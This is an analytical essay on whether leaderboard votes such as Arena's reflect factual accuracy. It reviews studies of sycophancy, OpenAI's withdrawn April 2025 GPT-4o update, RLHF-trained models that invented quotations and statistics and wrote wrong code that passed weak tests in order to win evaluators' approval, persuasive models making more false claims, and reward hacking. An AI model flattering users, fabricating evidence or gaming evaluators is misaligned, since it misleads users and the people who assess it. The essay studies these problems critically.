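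All values in this example are assumed. A visitor asks about the history of the Eiffel Tower. Answer A makes five claims, with truth probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, which average 0.82. Answer B makes two claims, at 0.96 and 0.92, which average 0.94. If T is 0.05, A's factual outcome is 0.08 and B's is 0.92. The visitor votes for A because it is more detailed. If Arena had checked every battle, this one would count as 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.08, or 0.77 of a win for A. If A and B had equal ratings before the battle, A's rating would rise about half as much as it would from the vote alone.

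If A wins 60% of the votes against B over many battles but averages only 0.3 on facts, the combined result is 52.5%, and A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 17. A would fall behind B if its factual average dropped below 0.2.

Even if factual accuracy counts for 25% of the score, the less accurate model can still come out ahead. In the first section's example, a model that is right 70% of the time won 56% of battles against one that is right 80% of the time. If each answer contains one claim and the checkers make no mistakes, the less accurate model averages about 45% against the other model on facts. Its combined result is about 53%, which roughly halves its lead. Accuracy would have to count for more than 50% of the score to put the more accurate model first.

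Arena also needs a rule for answers that make no checkable claims.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factual outcome |
|---|---|
| Both | Depends on the gap between their averages |
| Only one, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | That answer loses |
| Neither | None, so only the vote counts |

A model that refuses every question can therefore never lose a factual comparison. Arena relies on the votes to lower such a model's score, and they should be enough. If the model won 10% of votes against a rival and tied every factual comparison, its combined result would be 20%, which would put it about 240 points behind the rival.

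### Which companies' models rise and fall

As the factuality weight rises, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models lose or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Most open-weight models also fall, though Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 do not.

Most of the models that voters rank highest lose points when accuracy is added to the score. That alone does not show that wrong answers misled those voters, because models chosen for doing well on one measure tend to stand out less on another that is only loosely related to it.

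The changes over time are more worrying. Vote scores have climbed for nearly all the companies, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models had steadily become more factual. SpaceXAI's models became much less factual with the Grok 4.1 series, then improved. Google's and Anthropic's stayed about as factual over the past year, and the most factual Gemini models were still the older 2.5 series. Voters may have rewarded real improvements in coding, reasoning or writing that a fact-check does not measure, or they may have rewarded likeability. These results predate the Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2, which were near the top of the list in November.

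### What the fact-check can get wrong

An average accuracy score treats every claim as equally important. Suppose two answers about a painkiller each make ten claims. The first gets nine right but gives a dangerously high maximum dose. The second gives the right dose but gets two dates wrong in the drug's history. The first answer scores 90% and the second 80%, even though the first answer's error could put someone in hospital.

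Averaging also rewards safe claims. An answer with one true claim and one false one scores about 50%, but adding eight obvious truths would raise it to about 90% without correcting the error. A model could also score well by leaving out useful details that might be wrong. A laboratory that trained for the factual score would therefore have reason to prefer obvious statements to informative ones.

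Arena acknowledges part of this problem. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and compares a helpful, detailed answer that is 90% true with a brief one that is entirely true. Arena thinks people would choose the brief answer only when the stakes were extremely high, which is its main reason for not setting the weight at 100%. Users cannot choose their own weight, although a lawyer and someone planning a holiday would probably want different ones.

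The checkers can also be wrong. Arena's announcement gives no error rate for them and does not name the AI models they use. Random mistakes would hardly change the gap between models. If the checkers misjudged 5% of claims at random, two models whose claims were 92% and 87% true would score about 88% and 83%. Mistakes that favour particular models would be much worse, because checking more claims would not remove them. Calibration might not remove them either, since the probabilities can be right on average while the checkers overestimate the accuracy of one company's models and underestimate that of another's.

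Evidence from AI judges gives some reason to expect such mistakes. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) argue that much of this apparent favouritism has another cause. A judge often compares answers to questions that it got wrong itself, and it would assess those answers unreliably whoever had written them. They estimate that accounting for this could reduce the measurement error in studies of self-preference by almost 90%. If they are right, AI checkers may be least reliable on the difficult claims where a fact-check would be most useful. Arena's checkers have an advantage over these judges because they search for evidence and assess one claim at a time, with several checkers for each claim.

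Searching the web doesn't always expose a false claim. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked facts in a small set of conversations with chatbots and found "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat. A search agent could find such a figure on several respectable pages and mark it as true.

The check also cannot catch some falsehoods. If a model says that it ran a program's tests and they all passed, no web page can show whether it did. The web is also little help in checking a summary of a user's private document. Another ranking, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), covers this last case. It averages four automated tests of factuality, one of which measures whether long answers stick to documents that the user provides. The other three cover questions about images, questions answered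 from memory, and questions that require a search. The ranking does not include votes, so a pleasant style cannot make up for errors unless it raises the automated judges' scores.

### The weak link between votes and facts

Arena found a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and their factual scores. The models people prefer tend to be slightly more accurate, but a model's vote score is a poor predictor of its accuracy. Arena describes the two signals as "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated.

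The correlation probably understates the link across all models, because the models in Arena's 2026 battles were mostly strong. Tall people are much better at basketball than short people on average, but among professionals, height is a poor guide to who scores most. If votes and accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 across every model ever released, the correlation would be about 0.4 among models whose vote scores varied only a third as much, even with the same underlying relationship. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* describes the same effect in ordinary tests, which agree more closely when they cover models released years apart. Checker errors would weaken the correlation further.

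This defence of the votes has limits, because people hardly need a leaderboard to know whether a 2026 model is more accurate than a 2023 model. Most people who consult one are choosing between strong recent models, so the weak correlation is more relevant to them.

The correlation also compares model averages, so it does not show how often a voter picks the more accurate of two answers. Voters might usually notice false claims, but the top models might make so few noticeable errors that other qualities decide their ranks.

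### Ratings compared with tests that have known answers

Tests with fixed questions and known answers also measure accuracy. Researchers usually compare test rankings with vote rankings using rank correlation, which runs from 1 when the two lists are in the same order to −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Huang and colleagues recently used RSI Arena to collect votes on ten newly trained chatbots. The ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with SciCode, a test of scientific programming, 0.77 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.75 with BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The correlation with progress on all 12 of the study's tests was similar, at about 0.7. The highest correlation was 0.95, with WildBench, in which an AI judge rates chat answers. It matches people's votes better than the tests with known answers do, possibly because the AI judge also responds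 to completeness and presentation.

Of the ten models, the one trained by Muse, Meta's AI, had the highest score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, but visitors marked it down. It reasoned at length before answering, and in 8.6% of its answers it used up its whole allowance and the site had to ask for a final answer. Visitors couldn't see the reasoning and often got only a short reply. They were right to mark the model down, because a hurried answer was not much use to them, however able the model was.

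With a correlation of 0.8, votes in RSI Arena predicted test results about as well as one test usually predicts another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which means that two tests put a random pair of models in the same order roughly three times out of four. But almost any measure of strong and weak models will correlate with the others, because a better model tends to be better at most things. A high correlation therefore shows that votes reflect general ability, not that voters recognise correct answers.

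The results are more mixed when Arena's ratings are compared with models' scores on separate skills. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave 44 tests to 60 models and grouped the tests into eight skills based on which scores rose and fell together. For the 13 models that also had Arena ratings, the average score across the eight skills had a correlation of 0.73 with those ratings.

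General language understanding and specialist knowledge, such as medicine and law, correlated strongly with the ratings, while numerical precision, faithfulness to a source and graduate-level reasoning correlated weakly. Models that did well on tests of strict logical inference and avoiding bias tended to do worse on Arena. Maimon and colleagues argue that voters favour fluent, brief and confident answers over those that take careful checking. Their data cannot show this, because they compared model averages and did not examine what voters noticed in particular answers. Longer answers also usually win on Arena, which contradicts the claim about brevity.

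The two studies got different results for GPQA, which correlated weakly with Arena's ratings among the thirteen models and strongly among the ten in RSI Arena. The thirteen were established models from different companies, while some of the ten were bad at answering questions, which would lower both their ratings from voters and their test scores.

For models that search the web, comparisons of human votes with test scores range from close agreement to almost complete reversal. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared December 2025 ratings from Arena's Search leaderboard with six existing tests of online research.

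| Test | Rank correlation with Search ratings | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 0.76 | 5 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.40 | 4 |
| LiveNewsBench | 0.20 | 4 |
| LiveSearchBench | −0.11 | 4 |
| LiveResearchBench | −0.63 | 4 |
| Deep Research Bench (FutureSearch) | −0.90 | 6 |

These numbers are weak evidence. With only four models, two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in 24. Most of the ratings were also very close. GPT-5.1 led the six models with 1,201 points, but the other five had between 1,125 and 1,142, so the formula gave the second-placed model only about a 52% chance of beating the sixth. A slightly different set of votes could have reordered them and changed the correlations a great deal. The table is therefore not evidence that voters prefer worse researchers or that they can identify better ones.

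Gao and colleagues also built their own test, in which Gemini 3 Pro writes questions from live web pages and judges the answers. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the votes. It differed only in putting Perplexity's model above Claude Opus 4.1, which voters had placed just ahead. Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI judge marked Claude down for invented numbers that voters overlooked because it wrote so well. This is possible, but the two models were only 5 points apart in the votes, so the swap could easily be chance. After checking the facts, the judge also considered formatting and helpfulness, which may partly explain why it agreed with voters so closely.

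### Whether voters pick the answer that experts would

Agreement between voters and experts is more direct evidence about single votes. In the original Arena paper, Chiang and colleagues took 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had Berkeley graduate students, whom they call experts, judge the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

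Voters and experts agreed in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these ranges to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They attribute the experts' disagreements mainly to questions with no single right answer.

These agreement rates are high partly because the matches were one-sided. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 in 81% of battles, and the first expert did so in 89%. If both had picked winners at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time. The table compares each reported rate with the agreement expected by chance, assuming every judgement named a winner.

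| Who is compared | Against Llama 2 13B: reported (chance) | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo: reported (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 73% (75%) | 74% (67%) |
| Voters and second expert | 78% (73%) | 83% (71%) |
| First and second expert | 90% (79%) | 79% (76%) |

With 160 battles, each reported rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, and any ties would lower the agreement expected by chance. Voters agreed with experts clearly more often than chance in only one of the four comparisons. In the battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the experts also agreed with each other at close to the chance rate, so even careful judges often differ about which answer is better. The study is therefore weak evidence that a single vote identifies the better answer.

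The study is better evidence for model averages. Voters and both experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo to each of the weaker models by a wide margin. Its lead over Llama 2 would be about 250 points based on the voters' choices and 330 to 370 based on the experts'. Careless votes would produce this smaller gap, because random mistakes pull every result towards a tie without changing the order of the models. But these models were far apart in ability, so the study doesn't show whether votes can correctly rank two models of similar ability.

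*WikiChat* (2023) found that a very large difference in accuracy can have a small effect on ratings. Forty people each discussed a recent topic with either GPT-4 or WikiChat, a chatbot that bases its answers on Wikipedia. WikiChat's answers were 97.9% accurate, 55 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. On a scale of 1 to 5, users gave WikiChat an average of 3.8 and GPT-4 an average of 3.4, a statistically significant difference. But many people praised conversations that contained plausible errors they had not noticed. Each person saw only one chatbot, whereas an Arena voter sees two answers and might notice a mistake by comparing them.

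Side-by-side answers do not always expose mistakes either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examined 50 conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes, though that is far too few to estimate how often this happens. In another conversation, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the chatbot until it invented something. Whether a vote reflects accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the voter already knows the subject, and Arena's ratings give an expert's vote no more weight than a beginner's. Training models on such votes could also teach them to make errors that are harder to notice.

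In the harshest assessment of Arena's voters, Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human evaluation of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes. In one example, voters chose an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly said that they differ; the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another example, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

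Both examples are clear errors, and they show that a wrong answer can win. The 52% is much harder to interpret because Surge AI's article does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or how it counted ties. If every comparison had a winner, random votes would disagree with reviewers half the time, so Arena's voters would be slightly worse than chance. The experts in Chiang and colleagues' study disagreed with voters in only 17% to 27% of battles, though those battles were between models of very different ability. The 52% would be plausible if Surge AI sampled close battles or counted every tie as a disagreement, but it should not be treated as the error rate of Arena's votes.

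Arena could settle much of this dispute by publishing how often voters chose the more accurate answer, and how that varied with the size of the accuracy gap, the subject and the length of the answers. For each of the roughly 170,000 battles in its audit, it already has the visitor's vote and a factual score for each answer.

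## Confidence, flattery and persuasion in answers that win votes

Voters who cannot check an answer have to judge it by other signs, such as the sources it cites, its level of detail and how sure it sounds. These signs are often useful, because a model that has found good evidence can cite it. But a model can also show the same signs without good evidence, and it can win approval by agreeing with the user or by arguing well for a wrong answer.

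### Citations, detail and a confident tone

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how citations relate to votes. They analysed 12,652 votes collected from March to May 2025 in Arena's section for models that search the web, adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula as style control does. The coefficient for the number of sources cited was 0.209, so a typical advantage in citations corresponded to about 36 rating points, or a 55% chance of beating a model with the same rating. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

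For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare each claim with the page cited for it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.29), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues' sample is too small to establish their conclusion that voters don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. By a rough calculation, 800 votes leave a margin of error of at least 0.14 on each coefficient, so a supporting citation could help an answer noticeably more than an irrelevant one. There is stronger evidence that irrelevant citations did not put voters off.

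The votes also can't show that adding citations to an answer would make it win, because a model that cites more pages may have done more research. Sonar Pro, a model from the search company Perplexity, won 63.9% of its battles in a version that retrieved more text from the web and 57.6% in a version that retrieved less. A claim with an irrelevant citation could also still be correct, since some of the models had cited a loosely related page or drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the page.

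Voters can have sensible reasons for a preference that looks bad, as their reaction to Wikipedia shows. Answers that cited it did slightly worse than others, while answers that cited blogs and social media did slightly better. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia, they found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a current topic. For example, one visitor asked for sports news, and the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

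*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether detail leads people to trust wrong answers. Participants saw questions along with an AI model's answer and explanation, and judged how likely the answer was to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, they would have been more confident in a right answer than a wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, would have been higher for the right answer at least 75% of the time.

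In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. People trusted the long explanations more, but the extra text did not help them recognise correct answers. They favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

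People had less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not sure", and they were better at judging whether answers were correct when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. A model that admits its doubts therefore helps its readers, but it may lose votes to a rival that always sounds certain. Steyvers and colleagues did not test this, because their participants judged the correctness of one answer at a time rather than choosing the one they preferred.

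An older experiment gives some reason to expect such a penalty. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer the same kinds of requests either assertively or cautiously. One group of paid annotators rated the answers' quality, another marked their errors, and the researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves. The annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the models' ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

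Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 in this study. Part of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality, since telling the models to be cautious raised their refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues also point out that people may perceive good answers as more assertive. The models were far weaker than today's, and people who have used chatbots for years may be less impressed by a confident one.

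### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied it in advice about personal conflicts. They found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In Reddit forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

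In the most realistic of three experiments on how people respond to agreement from a chatbot, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat the person's actions as justified or to one instructed to treat them as unjustified. People who got agreement rated the quality of the answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. But they were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

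The spread of ratings, estimated from the study's margin of error, suggests that a randomly chosen rating from the group that got agreement would be higher than one from the other group roughly 59% of the time. If Arena's visitors voted in the same way, agreement would give a chatbot a lead of just over 60 points on prompts of this kind. However, each participant in the study saw only one chatbot. A visitor who sees flattery next to criticism might notice what the flattering answer leaves out, or might just enjoy it more.

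The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery. Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people may have marked it down for being unfair. They did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval.

The other two experiments are less open to this objection. Participants imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict against them. The critical reply was more likely to be right, but participants still rated the supportive one higher for quality. Across all three experiments, the difference in ratings was about 9% to 15%.

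Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A warm, informal style did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, so the effect came from what the reply said about their behaviour. LMArena's experimental adjustment for tone could therefore miss this kind of sycophancy, because a calm, neutral reply can still tell users they did nothing wrong.

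One of the experiments also found that people who thought a reply came from another person rated its quality 0.64 points higher than people who thought the same reply came from an AI. Arena avoids this kind of difference by hiding the models' names, but voters can still favor replies that agree with them.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

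OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores for the answers a model gives during training. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked useful when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

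Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The company also gave it to a small number of users, whose thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers and amount of ChatGPT use suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no pre-release test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

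OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It then said it would test new models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

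A thumbs-up probably rewards flattery more than an Arena vote does. A ChatGPT user rates a single answer from a product they have chosen, often in the middle of a personal conversation, and has no second answer to compare it with. OpenAI has seen cases where the model's memory of a user made its sycophancy worse. Arena's models have no information about the visitor beyond the current conversation, which is usually very short.

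The side-by-side comparisons in OpenAI's user tests were much more like Arena's battles. But OpenAI describes only the overall result of those tests, so it is unclear whether the update did well in direct comparisons or only on thumbs ratings. The episode is strong evidence that users' approval can mislead a company, but much weaker evidence about blind pairwise votes.

### Training models to win approval

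OpenAI did not publish figures on whether the update changed the model's accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and accuracy together in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common training method. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that the reward model gives it higher scores. One of the experiments used a reward model trained on Arena's votes.

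The main task was to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for the choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the story, but it was typically about 5,000 tokens long, and most people would need around 15 minutes to read it. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
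|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. On the story questions, the trained models invented quotations and statistics, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the made-up statistics seemed to support it. The wrong programs became harder to read but still passed the simple tests the students wrote.

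In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with this experiment. The training code had cut each story to about 480 tokens, which left out the information needed for 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model did not see the story at all. The answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

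Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories and a newer model that could handle their length and reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They reran only the experiment that used general human preferences and did not repeat the human evaluation, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong could have become more convincing.

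These results suggest that training on approval is most dangerous when the rater cannot check the answer. An Arena visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject is much like the reward model that never saw the story, because both can judge only whether the answer sounds plausible. Visitors who can run the code they asked for are better able to check the answer.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, and they doubt only that the 2024 experiment shows how often it happens with feedback from paid annotators. Arena's voters ask their own questions, like users, but compare two answers without knowing where they came from, like annotators.

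### Persuasive models that make more false claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) set out to make their models persuasive, which Wen and colleagues had not tried to do. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, they used 19 language models to try to change their participants' minds on 707 political issues. They measured each person's agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

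Presenting plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies based on psychology, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies.

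Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model trained or told to supply more facts may run out of well-established ones. More claims would also mean more errors even if accuracy stayed the same. If 90% of claims are true, a conversation with 10 claims contains one false claim on average, and one with 25 contains two or three.

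In one of their training methods, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on past conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. The selected replies also contained more factual claims, but the method did not reward accuracy. A laboratory could try to win more Arena votes with the same procedure, using a reward model that predicts votes.

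Models need very little information about a person to be persuasive. Giving them details such as the person's initial views added only about 0.4 points on average, so the lack of personal information on Arena probably offers voters little protection. AI has also become more persuasive since these experiments, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it is now more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

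But changing someone's mind about politics is different from winning their vote on Arena. A person can be persuaded by an argument and still prefer another answer, and most Arena prompts don't ask for an argument. The experiments also used models that were explicitly told to persuade, so they show what a model could do if its developer rewarded persuasion, not that ordinary chatbots on Arena make this trade.

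### When preference and persuasion favour the truth

Persuasion can also help people find the right answer if someone equally persuasive argues the other side. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. One likely reason is that a skilled opponent can expose a false argument the judge would have missed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate also made models trained with feedback from AI judges less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly.

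An Arena battle offers only part of this protection. If the two answers contradict each other, the visitor learns that one of them must be wrong. But neither model receives the other's answer, so neither can point out the other's mistakes, and if both make the same error, the comparison doesn't reveal it.

Arena's votes provide some evidence that visitors reward better-informed answers. Miroyan and colleagues ran ordinary text battles between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations so that they could not sway voters. The version with search won 143 of the 544 battles, the other won 156, and the rest were ties. On prompts that asked for a specific fact, however, voters significantly preferred the version with search.

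Those answers usually contained more precise figures, dates and names. Voters may have recognised better information, or they may have taken precision as a sign of accuracy, as people do with citations. The study did not check which answers were correct, but a search gives a model access to current information, so the simpler explanation is that voters were often right.

Evidence that voters reward a model for admitting doubt or correcting them is harder to find. Steyvers and colleagues showed that people understand expressions of doubt, but not that they prefer answers containing them. There are some signs that a pleasant tone does little to win votes on Arena. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human judgements and found that Arena's votes did not appear to favour polite answers, while the others did. LMArena had also found that a very positive tone had only a small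 effect on votes. But a blunt answer can still be sycophantic if it tells visitors they are right.

Only one of the effects in these studies, the advantage of citations and length, has been measured directly in Arena's votes, and that evidence is correlational. The evidence that people reward sycophancy comes from experiments with single chatbots and from OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's votes, but the people who accepted the wrong answers were paid evaluators working under a time limit.

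Researchers could test for sycophancy on Arena by finding prompts in which the visitor states something false and measuring how often visitors choose an answer that corrects them over one that agrees. The effect on the ranking would also depend on how common such prompts are. Many visitors ask about software, where an answer that agrees with them can still contain code that fails to run.

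## Which causes of error in analyst polls also apply to AI leaderboards

Fund managers and Arena visitors vote under very different conditions, so findings about one group may not hold for the other.

| Possible cause of error | Analyst polls | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Visible names | Voters choose named people at named banks | The site hides the models' names until after the vote |
| Personal relationships | Voters may have dealt with an analyst for years | None, and most conversations last one or two turns |
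| The voter's stake | The fund's returns, but also the service it gets from the analyst | The visitor's own question, if the answer matters to them |
| The voter's expertise | Professional investors | Anyone, on any subject |
| Results before the next vote | A year of company profits and share prices | Rarely any |

Emery and Li called the All-America poll a popularity contest largely because being well known helped analysts win a title more than making good recommendations did. This finding doesn't transfer directly to Arena. Visitors who don't know which company made a model can't reward the company's fame or size, unless the model's style reveals the company. They also can't get private favours from a model, such as a meeting with a chief executive. Likeability can still raise a model's Arena rating, but it has to come from the answer itself, for example from its length or its agreement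 with the visitor.

Fang and Yasuda found that fund managers recognised some skill in the analysts they elected. But those voters followed shares for a living and had seen a year of recommendations turn out well or badly, so their success doesn't show that a leaderboard voter can recognise skill in two short texts on an unfamiliar subject.

Even fund managers learn imperfectly from results, since luck affects share prices and voters tend to forgive a star analyst's bad calls. Arena visitors have much less to learn from. They see the models' names after each vote, so they can learn what each model sounds like, but this doesn't teach them how to spot an error.

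A voter's stake improves votes only if it depends on the quality of the work. A fund that acts on bad research loses money, so its managers have a reason to notice mistakes. But the fund also benefits from analysts' quick replies and private meetings, so its managers have a reason to reward those too. An Arena visitor may badly need a correct answer, but already has both answers before voting and gains nothing by voting carefully.

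A user's expertise can change which model wins. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared models' answers from the viewpoints of three invented users. On standard test prompts, the beginner and the intermediate user favoured GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, over the stronger GPT-5.1, while the most expert user mostly favoured GPT-5.1. The small model tended to explain at length, while GPT-5.1 often went straight to the solution. A beginner may need the explanation, so the beginner's choice isn't necessarily a mistake. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit each user, GPT-5.1 did much better with the two less expert users.

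### How much a name can sway a vote

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested how authorship labels affect a choice between two texts. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style, such as a dream or Cockney dialect. One passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and the other from GPT-4. Some people saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

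Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. Correct labels reduced its share to 47.8%, and swapped labels raised it to 61.5%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the human label added about 48 points. Only 34 points separated the top fifteen models on Arena's November list, so an effect of that size could completely reorder them. Brand names probably have a smaller effect, because Claude and Gemini contrast much less starkly than a celebrated author and a machine.

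Other experiments with labels found weaker effects. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories 4.72 on average when the label named a human author and 4.52 when it named an AI. With about 250 readers, the margin of error was roughly 0.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) had 846 people choose between human and AI answers to popular questions from sites such as Quora. They preferred the AI answers whether or not they knew the source. The paper reports a statistically significant drop in this preference when people knew the source, but the estimated drop was only 2 or 3 percentage points. The significance test grouped participants by gender, which leaves far too few groups for a reliable result. A rough calculation from the 3,206 choices suggests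 that a drop this small could easily be due to chance.

A label can also lower people's trust without changing how they respond to the content. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a chatbot described as Chinese inspired less of one kind of trust before people talked to it, but its stated nationality made no significant difference to how much it then changed their opinions.

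There is less evidence on the names of AI models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, with a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap was smaller, but still present, after they used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The quality of their work depended on which model they had used, not on how it was described.

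Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure whether a model met people's expectations. Their experiment doesn't show this for Arena, because all their participants saw a model's name and Arena's voters do not. Their result is better read as support for Arena's design, since hiding names is one of the solutions they recommend. It raises more doubt about ratings that companies collect inside their own products, such as the thumbs-up votes in ChatGPT.

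They also report that the quality of people's finished work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. However, the quality grades were so noisy that they could easily hide a real link. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better.

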